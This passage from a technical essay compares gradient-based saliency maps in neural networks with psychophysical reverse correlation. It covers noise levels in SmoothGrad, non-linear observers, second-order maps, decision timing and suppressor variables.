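At noise level $\sigma$, the average gradient of the rippled line is $1 + 10e^{-5000\sigma^2}$. This is 10.95 at a noise level of 0.001, 7.07 at 0.01, 2.35 at 0.02 and 1.11 at 0.03. All four values are correct, but they apply to changes of different sizes.

The infidelity measure from the opening section, a map's mean squared error in predicting the effects of random changes, makes this exact. If the changes are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, minimising this error is a least-squares problem, and its solution is $\mathbb{E}[n f(x+n)]/\sigma^2$. So by this measure no other map of one weight per pixel predicts Gaussian changes of that size better than the classification image made with the same noise. For the rippled line and changes of about 0.1, a weight of 1 has an infidelity of 0.005, and the plain gradient of 11 has an infidelity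 of about 1.005. For changes of about 0.001, the gradient is far better than a weight of 1. (The best weights can still predict badly if the response is far from linear at that scale.)

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe the effect in terms of frequency. Frequency here means how rapidly the output oscillates as one pixel's value changes, not how fine the detail in the picture is. Differentiation amplifies rapid variations and noise suppresses them, so together they favour intermediate frequencies. For a ripple $\sin(kx)$, the gradient contributes a factor of $k$ and the noise a factor of $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. Their product is largest at $k = 1/\sigma$. With noise of 0.01, the averaged gradient is therefore most sensitive to ripples like the one in the example, while with noise of 0.1 it barely responds to them.

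Changing the noise level can also reverse the ranking of two pixels. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.1\sin(100x_2)$ with both pixels at zero. The gradient is $(1, 10)$, which ranks the second pixel much higher. With noise of 0.1, the average gradient is $(1, 0)$ to many decimal places, so the first pixel ranks higher. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that such contradictions can arise in a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients. They propose either choosing the noise level whose frequency band best matches the model's spectrum or combining maps from many noise levels.

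*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) uses a simpler rule to set the noise in its attribution method. For each image, it searches for the largest noise level at which the network's average output stays at 95% or more of the original. Psychophysicists need noise that misleads people fairly often, because a yes/no answer usually doesn't register the slight effects that show up in a network's graded score. In the third example, noise of 0.25 would change the answer on only about 3 trials in 100,000.

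Both approaches make the choice less arbitrary, but neither guarantees that the noise matches the changes of interest. Weak noise is suitable for testing how a slightly grainy camera affects a classifier, but testing what happens when a feature disappears requires much larger changes.

### Stable maps and faithful maps

Users of SmoothGrad often add noise because the plain gradient looks speckled. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether the speckle reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method. The rippled line shows that both can be true. Its steep gradient is a real property of the function, but it isn't useful for predicting how the function responds to changes much larger than the ripple.

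Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of smoothing. They trained two networks of the same design on separate sets of 500,000 photographs and compared their maps for the same test images. One comparison took the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each map and divided the number of shared pixels by the number that appeared in either set. This overlap was 0.061 for plain gradients and 0.122 for SmoothGrad with noise equal to 15% of the range of pixel values. Smoothing therefore improved agreement, but it remained low, with the two maps sharing roughly 110 of their top 500 pixels, up from fewer than 60.

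Smoothing also moved the maps away from the plain gradient. Ye and Farnia prove an upper limit on this distance that grows in proportion to $\sigma$, and in their experiments the distance increased steadily with the noise. They call this a loss of *fidelity* and describe a trade-off between stability and fidelity.

Ye and Farnia define fidelity as closeness to the plain gradient, which is different from faithfulness as used here. By their definition, the average of 1 for the rippled line has a large fidelity error of 10, though it predicts changes of 0.1 far better than the gradient does. Greater stability does not make a map more faithful either. Two networks trained on different photographs may rely on different pixels, and a faithful method should then give different maps. Ye and Farnia recognise that the best balance depends on the purpose, because fidelity matters more than stability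 for tracing the cause of a particular error, but less for finding a general pattern in the data.

### The cost of working without gradients

Estimates of the two sides of Stein's lemma have the same expected value but very different sampling errors. This is because a backward pass through the network returns one number for every pixel, while a query returns a single number from which the experimenter has to estimate the influence of all the pixels.

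The earlier observer, who weights all 4,096 pixels of a picture equally, has a linear score, so one backward pass returns the exact template. The experimenter can instead estimate the template by averaging noise times score, after subtracting the score of the original image to reduce variability. Bringing each pixel's expected value to two standard errors then takes about four queries per pixel, or 16,400 in all. Yes/no answers required about 26,000, so reading the score reduces the number of queries by only a little over a third. A linear regression on the scores would recover this template exactly from 4,097 queries, one for each pixel and one for the constant, but that number also grows linearly with the number of pixels.

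Agarwal and colleagues find a similar gap in their theoretical limits for non-linear functions. The number of samples sufficient to reach a given accuracy with $d$ inputs grows as $\ln d$ for SmoothGrad and as $d \ln d$ for C-LIME, if everything else stays fixed. In their experiments the two methods agreed closely after only about 100 samples, but the networks had between 2 and 15 inputs, so we can infer little about images from this result. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, and at four queries per value the simple average would need about 600,000 queries.

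*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) used the gradient-free estimate, the left side of the identity, to search for small image changes that would fool a noise-smoothed classifier. The attack was weak, and the paper suggests that the estimate was too variable. Reducing the noise level doesn't necessarily help, because when the response is a yes or no, less noise makes informative answers rarer.

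### Maps that fall outside the identity

The identity covers the signed average of true gradients. Several popular maps don't qualify.

Guided backpropagation drops negative values that a true gradient keeps. Suppose a network computes $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, 0) - \max(x_2, 0)$ and both inputs equal 1. The gradient is $(1, -1)$, and reverse correlation with noise of 0.1 gives the same result. Guided backpropagation gives $(1, 0)$, which wrongly implies that the second input has no effect. Reverse correlation cannot produce that map at any noise level, because the average gradient for the second input is always negative.

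Gradient times input depends on how the pixels are coded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that classify handwritten digits and behave identically. One receives pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other receives the same images coded from −1 to 0, with its internal constants adjusted to compensate. Their gradients are identical, but a black pixel is 0 in one coding and −1 in the other, so gradient times input always scores it zero in the first network and can give it any score in the second. Reverse correlation isn't affected, since the same noise produces the same responses under both codings. The identity between a classification image and an averaged gradient doesn't cover integrated gradients either, because that method averages along a line rather than over noisy versions of the original image.

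As Sarpong and Commey point out, the identity fails even for SmoothGrad if the software takes absolute values before averaging. With the rippled line and noise of 0.1, the average of the absolute gradients is about 6.4 instead of 1, because the steep rises and falls no longer cancel. The ripple therefore appears important in the map again. Taking the absolute value after averaging loses only the sign.

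### Changing the gradients without changing a decision

So far $f$ could be any response, but the choice of response matters as much as the choice of noise. Most saliency methods differentiate the score of one class. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that such a score has no fixed meaning on its own.

A typical classifier computes a score $f_i(x)$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

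$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} .$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score leaves the probabilities, the decisions and the usual training loss unchanged for every image, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. But the gradient of each score changes from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be any function.

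For example, suppose a network that tells 7s from 1s scores "7" as the bar pixel's brightness and "1" as the negative of that brightness. It ignores the corner pixel, so the gradient of the "7" score with respect to the bar and corner pixels is $(1, 0)$. Adding five times the corner pixel's brightness to both scores changes this gradient to $(1, 5)$. The map now marks the corner as five times as important as the bar, though changing the corner can't alter the decision.

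SmoothGrad doesn't solve this problem, because it averages $\nabla g$ along with the rest of the gradient. Reverse correlation doesn't solve it either if the experimenter records the class score. Recording *decisions* does solve it, because the original and altered networks give the same answer to every noisy image, so the sums and averages are identical after every trial, whatever the kind of noise. Someone with access to the gradients can also avoid the problem by differentiating a class probability or the difference between two class scores, since $g$ cancels in both.

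The usual gradients of class scores nevertheless tend to look sensible, and Srinivas and Fleuret set out to explain why. They note that one can read the scores as a model of the images, in which $f_i(x)$ is, up to a constant, the log probability of image $x$ within class $i$. The gradient then shows which changes would make the image more typical of its class. To test this, they trained networks on small photographs with an added penalty that brought this implicit model closer to the real images. The gradients became more structured and did better on tests of explanatory power, while pushing the model away from the real images had the opposite effect. They conjecture that ordinary training produces some of this alignment by accident. If so, a map can show a recognisable object partly because the scores model what such objects look like, whether or not the decision depends on those details.

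Adding $g$ to every score can also change the result of a common test of saliency maps, which removes the pixels that a map ranks as least important and measures how much the class score changes. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend also measuring the change in the class probabilities or in the network's accuracy.

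## When a non-linear observer misleads the method

An averaged gradient is a poor summary when the gradients differ in sign from image to image. If brightening a pixel raises the response to half of the noisy images and lowers the response to the rest, the pixel's entry in the map can be zero, as it would be for a pixel that the observer ignores.

### Two observers with blank maps

Let $x$ be the brightness of a patch relative to a grey background, and let the observer's response be $f(x) = x^2$. The experimenter probes around zero, so every stimulus is plain grey plus noise $n$. A patch brighter than grey produces the same response as one that is darker by the same amount, so $n$ cancels against $-n$ in the reverse-correlation average, and $\mathbb{E}[n \cdot n^2] = 0$. If the observer instead answers "yes" whenever $x^2 > 1$, the noise averages zero on both "yes" and "no" trials, so the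 map is blank even though the patch alone determines every answer.

The other observer sees two patches and responds to their product, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$. It says "yes" when both are brighter than grey or both are darker. The answer is "yes" half the time whatever the brightness of the first patch, because the second is equally likely to be on the same side of grey or the opposite side. Neither patch has any average effect on the answer, so this observer's map is blank too.

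In work on nerve cells, Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, exclude squaring and other symmetric responses from the cases that averaging can handle. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, give the example of the standard model of complex cells in the visual cortex, which squares the outputs of two filters and adds them. This model's average map is zero everywhere.

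People can behave in much the same way. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* (Neri, 2018) describes an experiment in which nine observers looked for a bar that was randomly either brighter or darker than the background. A weighted sum of brightnesses is useless for this task because the bright and dark bars cancel out on average. At low contrast, the observers' averaged maps were almost featureless, even though each person completed about 11,000 trials.

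Gradient maps share this problem at the grey image, where the gradients of $x^2$ and $x_1x_2$ are both zero. They do better away from grey, where the gradient of $x^2$ is 2 for a bright patch with $x = 1$ and −2 for a dark patch with $x = -1$. Each value is correct for small changes to its own image, and the two cancel only if they are averaged.

A gradient at a single image can still miss the interaction between inputs. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, the product is 2 and its gradient is $(1, 2)$. Setting either patch to grey lowers the response by 2, as the gradient predicts. Setting both to grey also lowers it by 2, but the gradient predicts a drop of 4.

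Squaring the gradients before averaging them prevents the cancellation. With unit-variance noise around grey, the product $x_1 x_2$ and the sum $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$ have the same squared map, $(1, 1)$, although the patches act separately in the sum. The map correctly shows that both patches matter, but not how the observer combines them.

### Comparing the spread of the noise

The noise in the two piles has the same average but differs in other statistics. For the observer who says "yes" when $x^2 > 1$, unit noise has a variance of 2.53 in the "yes" pile and 0.29 in the "no" pile. For the product observer, the noise in each patch has a variance of 1 in both piles, but the *covariance* between the patches, the average product of their noise values, is 0.64 after "yes" and −0.64 after "no".

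Second-order reverse correlation looks for such differences. In its simplest form it computes

$$C = \mathrm{cov}(n \mid \text{yes}) - \mathrm{cov}(n \mid \text{no}),$$

a table with one row and one column for each pixel. The diagonal holds the differences in variance, and the other entries hold the differences in covariance. For the product observer,

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.27 \\ 1.27 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

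To find the patterns behind such a table, researchers compute its *eigenvectors*, here the directions in which the spread of the noise differs most between the piles. For the product observer, these are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Noise along $(1, 1)$, which brightens or darkens both patches together, varies more on "yes" trials, while noise along $(1, -1)$, which brightens one patch and darkens the other, varies more on "no" trials. This recovers the rule, because $x_1x_2 = \tfrac14\big[(x_1+x_2)^2 - (x_1-x_2)^2\big]$.

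The second-order map also has a counterpart in calculus. Applying Stein's lemma twice gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(n_in_j - \sigma^2\delta_{ij})\,f(x+n)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[n_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x+n)\Big],$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. For a smooth response, both sides equal the average second derivative, which is 2 for $x^2$ and 1 for the interaction in $x_1x_2$. The right side needs only first derivatives, so someone who has run SmoothGrad already has the ingredients. Instead of averaging the gradients, they can multiply each gradient by the noise that produced it and average the products.

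Computing second derivatives directly can fail because many networks consist of pieces like $\max(x, 0)$, which are straight lines joined at a kink. For example, the function $|x| = \max(x,0) + \max(-x,0)$ has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at the kink, so averaging the computed second derivative over noisy copies of the input gives zero. With unit noise around zero, both sides of the formula give 0.80 once the kink is included.

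### What the second-order map costs

Each of Neri's stimuli consisted of only 13 vertical bars, so a first-order map has 13 weights and a second-order map has 91 distinct entries. The second-order map for an image of 64 by 64 pixels would have about 8.4 million.

The signal in each entry also shrinks faster as the number of pixels grows. Suppose an observer weights $m$ pixels equally, squares the weighted sum and says "yes" half the time. Each covariance then differs between the piles by about $1.7/m$, with a standard error of about $2/\sqrt N$ after $N$ trials. The difference reaches two standard errors after about $5.4m^2$ trials, compared with the earlier figure of about $6.3m$ for a linear observer without internal noise. That is roughly 900 trials instead of 80 for 13 bars, and 91 million instead of 26,000 for 4,096 pixels.

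If a few templates generate all the covariances, there is no need to measure each one separately. An eigenvector combines evidence from the whole table, so it can be detected with far fewer trials than the individual entries. Samengo and Gollisch note that the models behind this analysis typically have far fewer filters than the stimulus has dimensions. That is plausible for a nerve cell early in the visual system, but harder to assume for a large network that recognises a thousand kinds of object.

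A less demanding option is to compute only the diagonal. Parise and Ernst (2017), in *Noise, multisensory integration, and previous response in perceptual disambiguation*, showed three people two bars moving towards each other in flickering noise and asked whether the bars passed through each other or bounced. From about 10,000 trials per person, they made one map from the average brightness of the noise and another from its squared deviations, a measure of contrast. The contrast map, which needed only one number per pixel at each moment, closely resembled the moving bars and showed that high contrast along their paths made people more likely to report a bounce. But a diagonal map would be blank for the product observer, because the variance of each patch is the same in both piles.

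Standard covariance analysis also needs Gaussian noise, which is a stricter condition than averaging requires. If one template drives the response, an average recovers its direction as long as the noise is equally likely to point any way in the space of stimuli. Samengo and Gollisch illustrate the difference with two-pixel stimuli that all lie in a ring around zero. If a cell responds only when the first pixel is far from zero, the second must be close to zero on those trials, so the second pixel's variance changes even though the cell ignores it. With more pixels, the variance changes by the same amount in every irrelevant direction, and they use this to extend covariance analysis to non-Gaussian noise.

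### A target that could be anywhere

An observer that doesn't know where a target will appear has to watch many places. Suppose it watches 100 pixels and says "yes" if any of them exceeds a criterion. On trials with a target, the experimenter always adds it to pixel 1, but the observer doesn't use this regularity. If the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 1, a criterion of 2.76 gives 25% false alarms, and a target of brightness 3.20 gives 75% hits. The table shows the average noise on "yes" trials minus the average noise on "no" trials.

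| Trials | Pixel 1 | Each of the other 99 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Target absent | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Target present | 1.46 | 0.012 |

Without a target, any of the 100 pixels may cause a false alarm, so the signal in the map is faint and spread evenly. After 10,000 such trials, each pixel's value would be only about one and a half standard errors above zero. With a target, pixel 1 is usually close to the criterion, so its noise largely determines whether the observer says "yes".

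The target-absent map can be even emptier if the target has bright and dark parts. For example, an observer might look for a bright pixel with a dark one to its right, anywhere along a row. Each pixel in the middle of the row is the bright half of one possible target and the dark half of another, so the bright and dark effects cancel when averaged over false alarms.

As *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* explains, Tjan and Nandy dealt with uncertainty by using what they called a clamped signal. They analysed the noise that covered the target when the observer gave the wrong answer. In the example, the noise at pixel 1 averages −1.09 on these trials, while the noise at each other pixel averages −0.009. The target in effect ties the decision to one location, so the experimenter can see what the observer looks for there. But this clear map doesn't show the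 observer's search, so someone who saw only the target-present row of the table would conclude that the observer ignores 99 of the 100 pixels.

A plain gradient largely avoids the blurring. If the observer's score is the brightness of the brightest pixel, the gradient is 1 at that pixel and 0 everywhere else, so it shows which pixel determined the score for this image. SmoothGrad on a plain grey image gives each pixel 0.01, because each is the brightest in one noisy copy out of a hundred. But the plain gradient also hides the observer's search, because it doesn't show that any of the other 99 pixels could have determined the score. Image networks often take a maximum in a similar way, through *max pooling*, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values.

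### Decisions that unfold over time

When a stimulus lasts for about a second, reverse correlation can produce a map over time, with a weight for each moment. The same decline in these weights can occur because the observer's senses respond less to later parts of the stimulus or because the observer decides before the stimulus ends.

Consider an observer who sees four frames. Each gives evidence of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the observer adds them with equal weight. It decides as soon as the total reaches +2 or −2, and guesses if the total is still zero after the last frame. Half of the trials end after frame 2. Subtracting the average evidence on "−" answers from the average on "+" answers gives

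$$(1,\ 1,\ 0.5,\ 0.5),$$

because the last two frames have no effect on the trials that the observer has already settled. If the experimenter knows when each decision occurred and leaves out frames that came after it, the result is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, which correctly shows equal weights.

Okazawa, Sha and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical reverse correlation reflects both sensory and decision-making processes*, prove the general version for a *drift diffusion model*, in which an observer adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a bound at $+B$ or $-B$. If the bound stays constant and the response comes at the moment of decision, the map at time $t$ is

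$$K(t) = \frac{2\sigma_s^2}{B}\,w(t),$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the stimulus and $w(t)$ is the weight that the observer gives to it. Stopping at a bound therefore doesn't distort the shape of the map. The distortion comes from not knowing when the observer stopped.

Letting people respond as soon as they are ready only partly solves this, because signals take time to travel through the brain and to the muscles. If the four-frame observer needs two more frames to press a button, frames 3 and 4 appear before every response and the decline returns. A known, constant delay would be easy to remove, but real delays vary from trial to trial, often by about as much as the decision times.

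Other decision processes distort the map differently. If the observer needs less evidence as time passes, the falling bound makes the map rise. A more cautious observer, with a higher bound, produces a fainter map even if its senses are the same. Okazawa and colleagues also simulated observers in whom the effects of a falling bound and variable delays cancelled out, so even a flat map doesn't prove that the weights were constant.

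A map can also be aligned to the response instead of the start of the stimulus. The four-frame observer reaches a bound only when the last two frames agree, so its response-aligned map shows strong weights on those two frames and nothing before them. Maruyama, Ueno and Motoyoshi (2021), in *Response-locked classification image analysis of perceptual decision making in contrast detection*, found that maps aligned to people's responses differed sharply between fast and slow trials. Fast trials showed mainly positive weight about 300 milliseconds before the response, while slow trials showed mainly negative weight about 500 milliseconds before it. A model with one fixed filter and a total that gradually leaked away reproduced all of the maps, so the difference need not mean that people changed strategy.

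To separate the weights from the decision process, Okazawa and colleagues fitted drift diffusion models with constant weights to people's choices and reaction times, then used the fitted models to predict the maps. The predictions accounted for 57% of the variance in the maps in a moving-dots task with 13 participants. They accounted for 74% in a second experiment, in which nine people identified faces whose eyes, nose and mouth changed independently about nine times a second. The models were not fitted to the maps, so this is good evidence that the decision process caused much of the decline. When the researchers let the weights in the models change over time, the weights were still constant for 12 of the 13 people in the first experiment and all nine in the second.

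An ordinary image classifier processes the whole picture in a fixed number of steps, so this bias doesn't arise. It can arise in a model that processes a sequence and stops once its confidence is high enough. For the four-frame observer, the gradient of the final total (holding the stopping time fixed) is $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ on trials that end early and $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ on the rest. Each gradient is correct for its own trial, but their average is $(1, 1, 0.5, 0.5)$, the same misleading map as above. However, a researcher with access to the model can look up when it stopped, which nobody can do with a person.

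### When a linear map is good enough

No real observer is perfectly linear, but a linear map can still be a useful first approximation. How useful it is depends partly on where the experimenter probes. For the response $x^2$, a straight line accounts for 99.5% of the variance around $x = 1$ when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and two thirds when the standard deviation is 1. Around $x = 0$, it accounts for none of the variance, whatever the noise level.

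One way to check whether an observer is linear is to compare the maps from target-present and target-absent trials. For a linear observer, both have the shape of the template. The search observer fails this test badly. In more than 600,000 trials across several tasks, Neri found that people came much closer to passing it at high contrast than at low contrast. Consistent with this, the second-order maps showed more structure at low contrast. A linear template may therefore describe a person fairly well in one condition and poorly in another, even when the task stays the same.

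Two blank maps also pass this test, so the comparison is informative only if the maps contain something, and the covariances should be checked as well. A mismatch may be hard to explain. In the task with bright or dark bars, the two maps were roughly mirror images when both the contrast and the target were strong. Neri could reproduce this with a model but had no simple explanation for it.

Another check is whether the map predicts the observer's efficiency. Murray, Bennett and Sekuler show in *Classification images predict absolute efficiency* that a linear observer's map determines its efficiency, so a wrong prediction suggests that the linear model is inadequate. Conrey and Gold (2009) found that people recognising striped patches and three-dimensional objects in noise were more efficient than their linear maps predicted, and that the maps from different bins of trials were asymmetric.

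*Classification images aid understanding of visual task performance and diagnosis* points out that where the linear model fails, the map may still be useful for comparing a model with people. If a model and a person produce clearly different maps from the same stimuli, the model is wrong in some respect. A match is weaker evidence, because different observers can produce the same map. For example, an observer who averages two patches and one who responds only to the brighter patch both have the averaged gradient $(0.5, 0.5)$ around grey. Their second-order maps differ, because $\max(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac12|x_1 - x_2|$, and only the second observer responds to the difference between the patches.

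## Correlated inputs: what a model uses and what carries information

In most of the examples so far, the noise has varied independently from pixel to pixel. In photographs, however, neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together. When an experimenter relates pixel brightness to the observer's responses, a pixel that the observer ignores can therefore score highly just because its brightness varies with that of a pixel the observer uses.

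Take the observer with the template $w = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ again. Suppose each pixel has a variance of 1, adjacent pixels have a correlation of 0.5, and the two outer pixels have a correlation of 0.25. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, their covariance with the decision variable is

$$\mathrm{cov}(x, d) = \Sigma w = (1.1,\ 1.0,\ 0.5).$$

The third pixel now scores almost half as much as the first, though its true weight is zero. Multiplying the result by the inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ recovers the true weights, $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$. With Gaussian inputs and a non-linear observer, the same correction gives the averaged gradient, as in the formula shared by C-LIME and SmoothGrad.

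However, the correction can need many more trials. If two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, their sum has a variance of 3.9 and their difference a variance of 0.1. The experimenter needs about 39 times as many trials to estimate the difference between their weights as precisely as the sum. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are also strongly correlated, so fine detail has little variance, and the inverse matrix amplifies any sampling error there.

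### Natural images as stimuli

Psychophysicists treat $\Sigma w$ as a biased estimate of the template. *Reverse correlation of natural statistics for ecologically relevant characterization* (*Journal of Neurophysiology*, 2025) tested ways of removing the bias in human observers. It gives two conditions for recovering an undistorted template: the observer must match stimuli to a template, and the noise must be radially symmetric, meaning equally likely to point in any direction in the space of stimuli. White Gaussian noise is radially symmetric, but natural images aren't. If either condition fails, the estimate can become too distorted to interpret.

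Physiologists had tried many of the corrections on single nerve cells, but nobody had tried them on people. The study compared five, under conditions in which human vision resembles template matching to varying degrees. The most successful methods search directly for the template that best accounts for the responses. They include logistic regression and *maximally informative dimensions*, which looks for the direction in stimulus space that carries the most information about the response.

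One likely reason is that natural images are far from Gaussian, so a covariance matrix only partly describes them. The +1 or −1 noise in the earlier three-pixel experiment is an extreme case of non-Gaussian input. Its pixels are already uncorrelated, so correcting with the inverse covariance would leave the misleading map unchanged. A regression could still recover the right weights from enough trials if the observer had some internal noise.

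But the study also identified plausible situations in which the successful methods mislead, and it recommends caution. This could happen when the observer isn't a template matcher. Suppose the response is $x_1^2$, where $x_1$ is a standard normal brightness, and the observer ignores another input, $x_2 = x_1^2 - 1 + e$, where $e$ is independent noise with a variance of 2. A linear regression of the response on both inputs gives a weight of 0 to $x_1$, which the observer uses, and a weight of 0.5 to $x_2$, which it ignores.

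Experimenters who generate their own noise can remove correlations before anyone sees a stimulus. Even white noise has chance correlations. In a set of 1,000 random images, the correlation between any two pixels is typically about 0.03 in size. In *Stimulus whitening improves the efficiency of reverse correlation*, Compton, Roop and colleagues (2022) removed these correlations by transforming the stimuli, which is called *whitening*. In simulations, whitening improved efficiency by more than 85% for a given quality of estimate, and improved quality two- to fivefold for a given number of trials. Whitening is less useful for natural images because it removes the structure that experimenters use them for.

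### A heartbeat in two electrodes

For some purposes, the biased result is the one people want. Suppose one electrode records a brain signal $s$ mixed with the heartbeat $h$, and another records only the heartbeat:

$$x_1 = s + h, \qquad x_2 = h.$$

The signal and the heartbeat are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best template for recovering the signal is $w = (1, -1)$, since $x_1 - x_2 = s$. The heartbeat electrode is a suppressor variable, like the shadowed corner pixel in the opening section.

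The gradient of the decoder's output is $(1, -1)$, and reverse correlation with independent noise gives the same map. But if an experimenter relates the original recordings to the output, the result is

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A psychophysicist would multiply this by $\Sigma^{-1}$ to get back to $(1, -1)$. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), recommend going the other way. They start from the weights of a decoder and look for a *forward model*, which describes how the decoded signal $\hat s = w\cdot x$ appears in each channel:

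$$x = a\,\hat s + \varepsilon.$$

If the remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $\hat s$, the only solution is $a = \Sigma w/\mathrm{var}(\hat s)$. They call $a$ the *activation pattern*. Predicting each channel from the decoder's output with least squares gives the same result. In the heartbeat example the pattern is $(1, 0)$, so the bias that psychophysicists remove is, up to scale, the correction that neuroimaging researchers apply. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the template and the pattern have the same shape, so researchers who use white noise don't have to choose between them.

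The choice matters when someone wants to know where a signal is. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon deciding which brain tissue to remove. In one of their two-channel examples, the average of the first channel differs between two conditions (1.5 in one and −1.5 in the other) and the average of the second doesn't. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition. The best combination of the two reaches 0.92, but it gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, so a surgeon who cut where the weights were largest would cut in the wrong place. The same weights are right for a brain-computer interface, which needs to decode the signal accurately.

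The pattern also has a weakness, because it describes the decoder's output rather than the true signal. Suppose a worse decoder uses only the first electrode, so its template is $(1, 0)$. Its output still contains the heartbeat, so its pattern is $(1, 0.5)$. This pattern marks the second electrode, which the decoder ignores and which carries no information about the brain signal. Haufe and colleagues note that the patterns are only as correct as the decoder's decomposition.

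### What other methods give the suppressor

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* derives formulas for more than ten explanation methods on a two-input problem of this kind. The table shows the results of applying some of these formulas to the heartbeat example with the best decoder, assuming both sources are Gaussian.

| Measure | Signal plus heartbeat | Heartbeat alone |
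|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Rise in mean squared error after setting the channel's weight to zero | 2 | 1 |
| Rise in mean squared error after shuffling the channel's values across recordings | 4 | 2 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |
| FIRM: how much the average output varies with the channel's value | 0.71 | 0 |

LIME and integrated gradients also give the suppressor a score. The measures that give it zero use the correlations between the inputs, but using them isn't enough. SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, scores each input by how much revealing it changes the expected output, averaged over every order in which the inputs can be revealed. A version that accounts for correlations gives the heartbeat electrode a score of $x_1/4 - x_2/2$, which is rarely zero.

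Researchers often use tests like the zeroing and shuffling in the table to judge whether a saliency map is faithful. In both tests, the decoder does worse when the heartbeat channel is removed, so maps that mark this channel score better. This is the correct result for someone who wants to know what the decoder needs, though the paper treats it as a flaw in the tests.

### Images with known answers

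In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) built the same problem into 8-by-8-pixel images. The class affected blobs in the upper-left and lower-left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper-left and upper-right corners, and correlated noise covered the whole image. A classifier could therefore use the upper-right corner to subtract the distractor from the upper-left one, although the right half of the image carried no information about the class.

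The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. They scored each saliency method by the probability that it ranks a random class-related pixel above a random unrelated one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect map would score 1. At the highest signal strength, where the classifiers were almost always right, the activation pattern, FIRM and two neural-network versions of the pattern scored close to 1, while LIME and two shuffling methods scored about 0.6. Both shuffling methods assigned much more importance to the corner with only the distractor than to the corner with only the signal.

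Since these classifiers were linear, their weights completely describe how they respond to an image. A map that reproduced the weights exactly would still score lower for marking the upper-right corner. A low score therefore shows that a map is a poor guide to where the class information is, but not that it misrepresents the classifier. One result also suggests that the highest-scoring methods explain single decisions poorly. Their neural-network versions gave nearly the same map for an individual image as for the whole dataset, and the map barely resembled the image. Wilming and colleagues think that the overall statistics of the training data dominated these maps.

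Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to non-linear problems. Each problem had 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, containing T-shaped or L-shaped figures made of four blocks. In one version, the figure could be anywhere and in any of four orientations. In another, every image contained both figures and the class depended on whether their signs matched, a larger version of the product observer from the previous section. The backgrounds were white noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Clark and colleagues compared sixteen saliency methods on three types of model, using only models that classified at least 80% of new images correctly.

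Smoothing the background made the maps worse in most cases. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors, since background pixels near a figure now help a model estimate and subtract the background underneath it. The classification results are consistent with this. In the simplest problem, the linear model reached 89.7% accuracy on white noise and 100% on smoothed noise, even though the figure was fainter against the smoothed background. But the fainter figure makes it hard to say how much of the drop in map quality came from the correlations.

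On smoothed backgrounds, an edge detector that did not use the models beat nearly every saliency method in the moving-figure and two-figure problems. Sharp figures on a smooth background are ideal for an edge detector, so this ranking partly reflects the choice of images. The neural-network versions of the pattern did best when both figures were fixed in place but worse when the figure moved, and no method was best overall.

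### A pattern for one image

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, introduced PatternLocal to calculate a separate pattern for each image. It first fits a linear approximation to the model around the image, as LIME does. Then it takes the training images, gives more weight to those close to the image in question, and computes the covariance between each input and the output of the linear approximation. Dividing by the variance of that output gives the local pattern. (In practice the method also adds a penalty to stabilise the estimate.)

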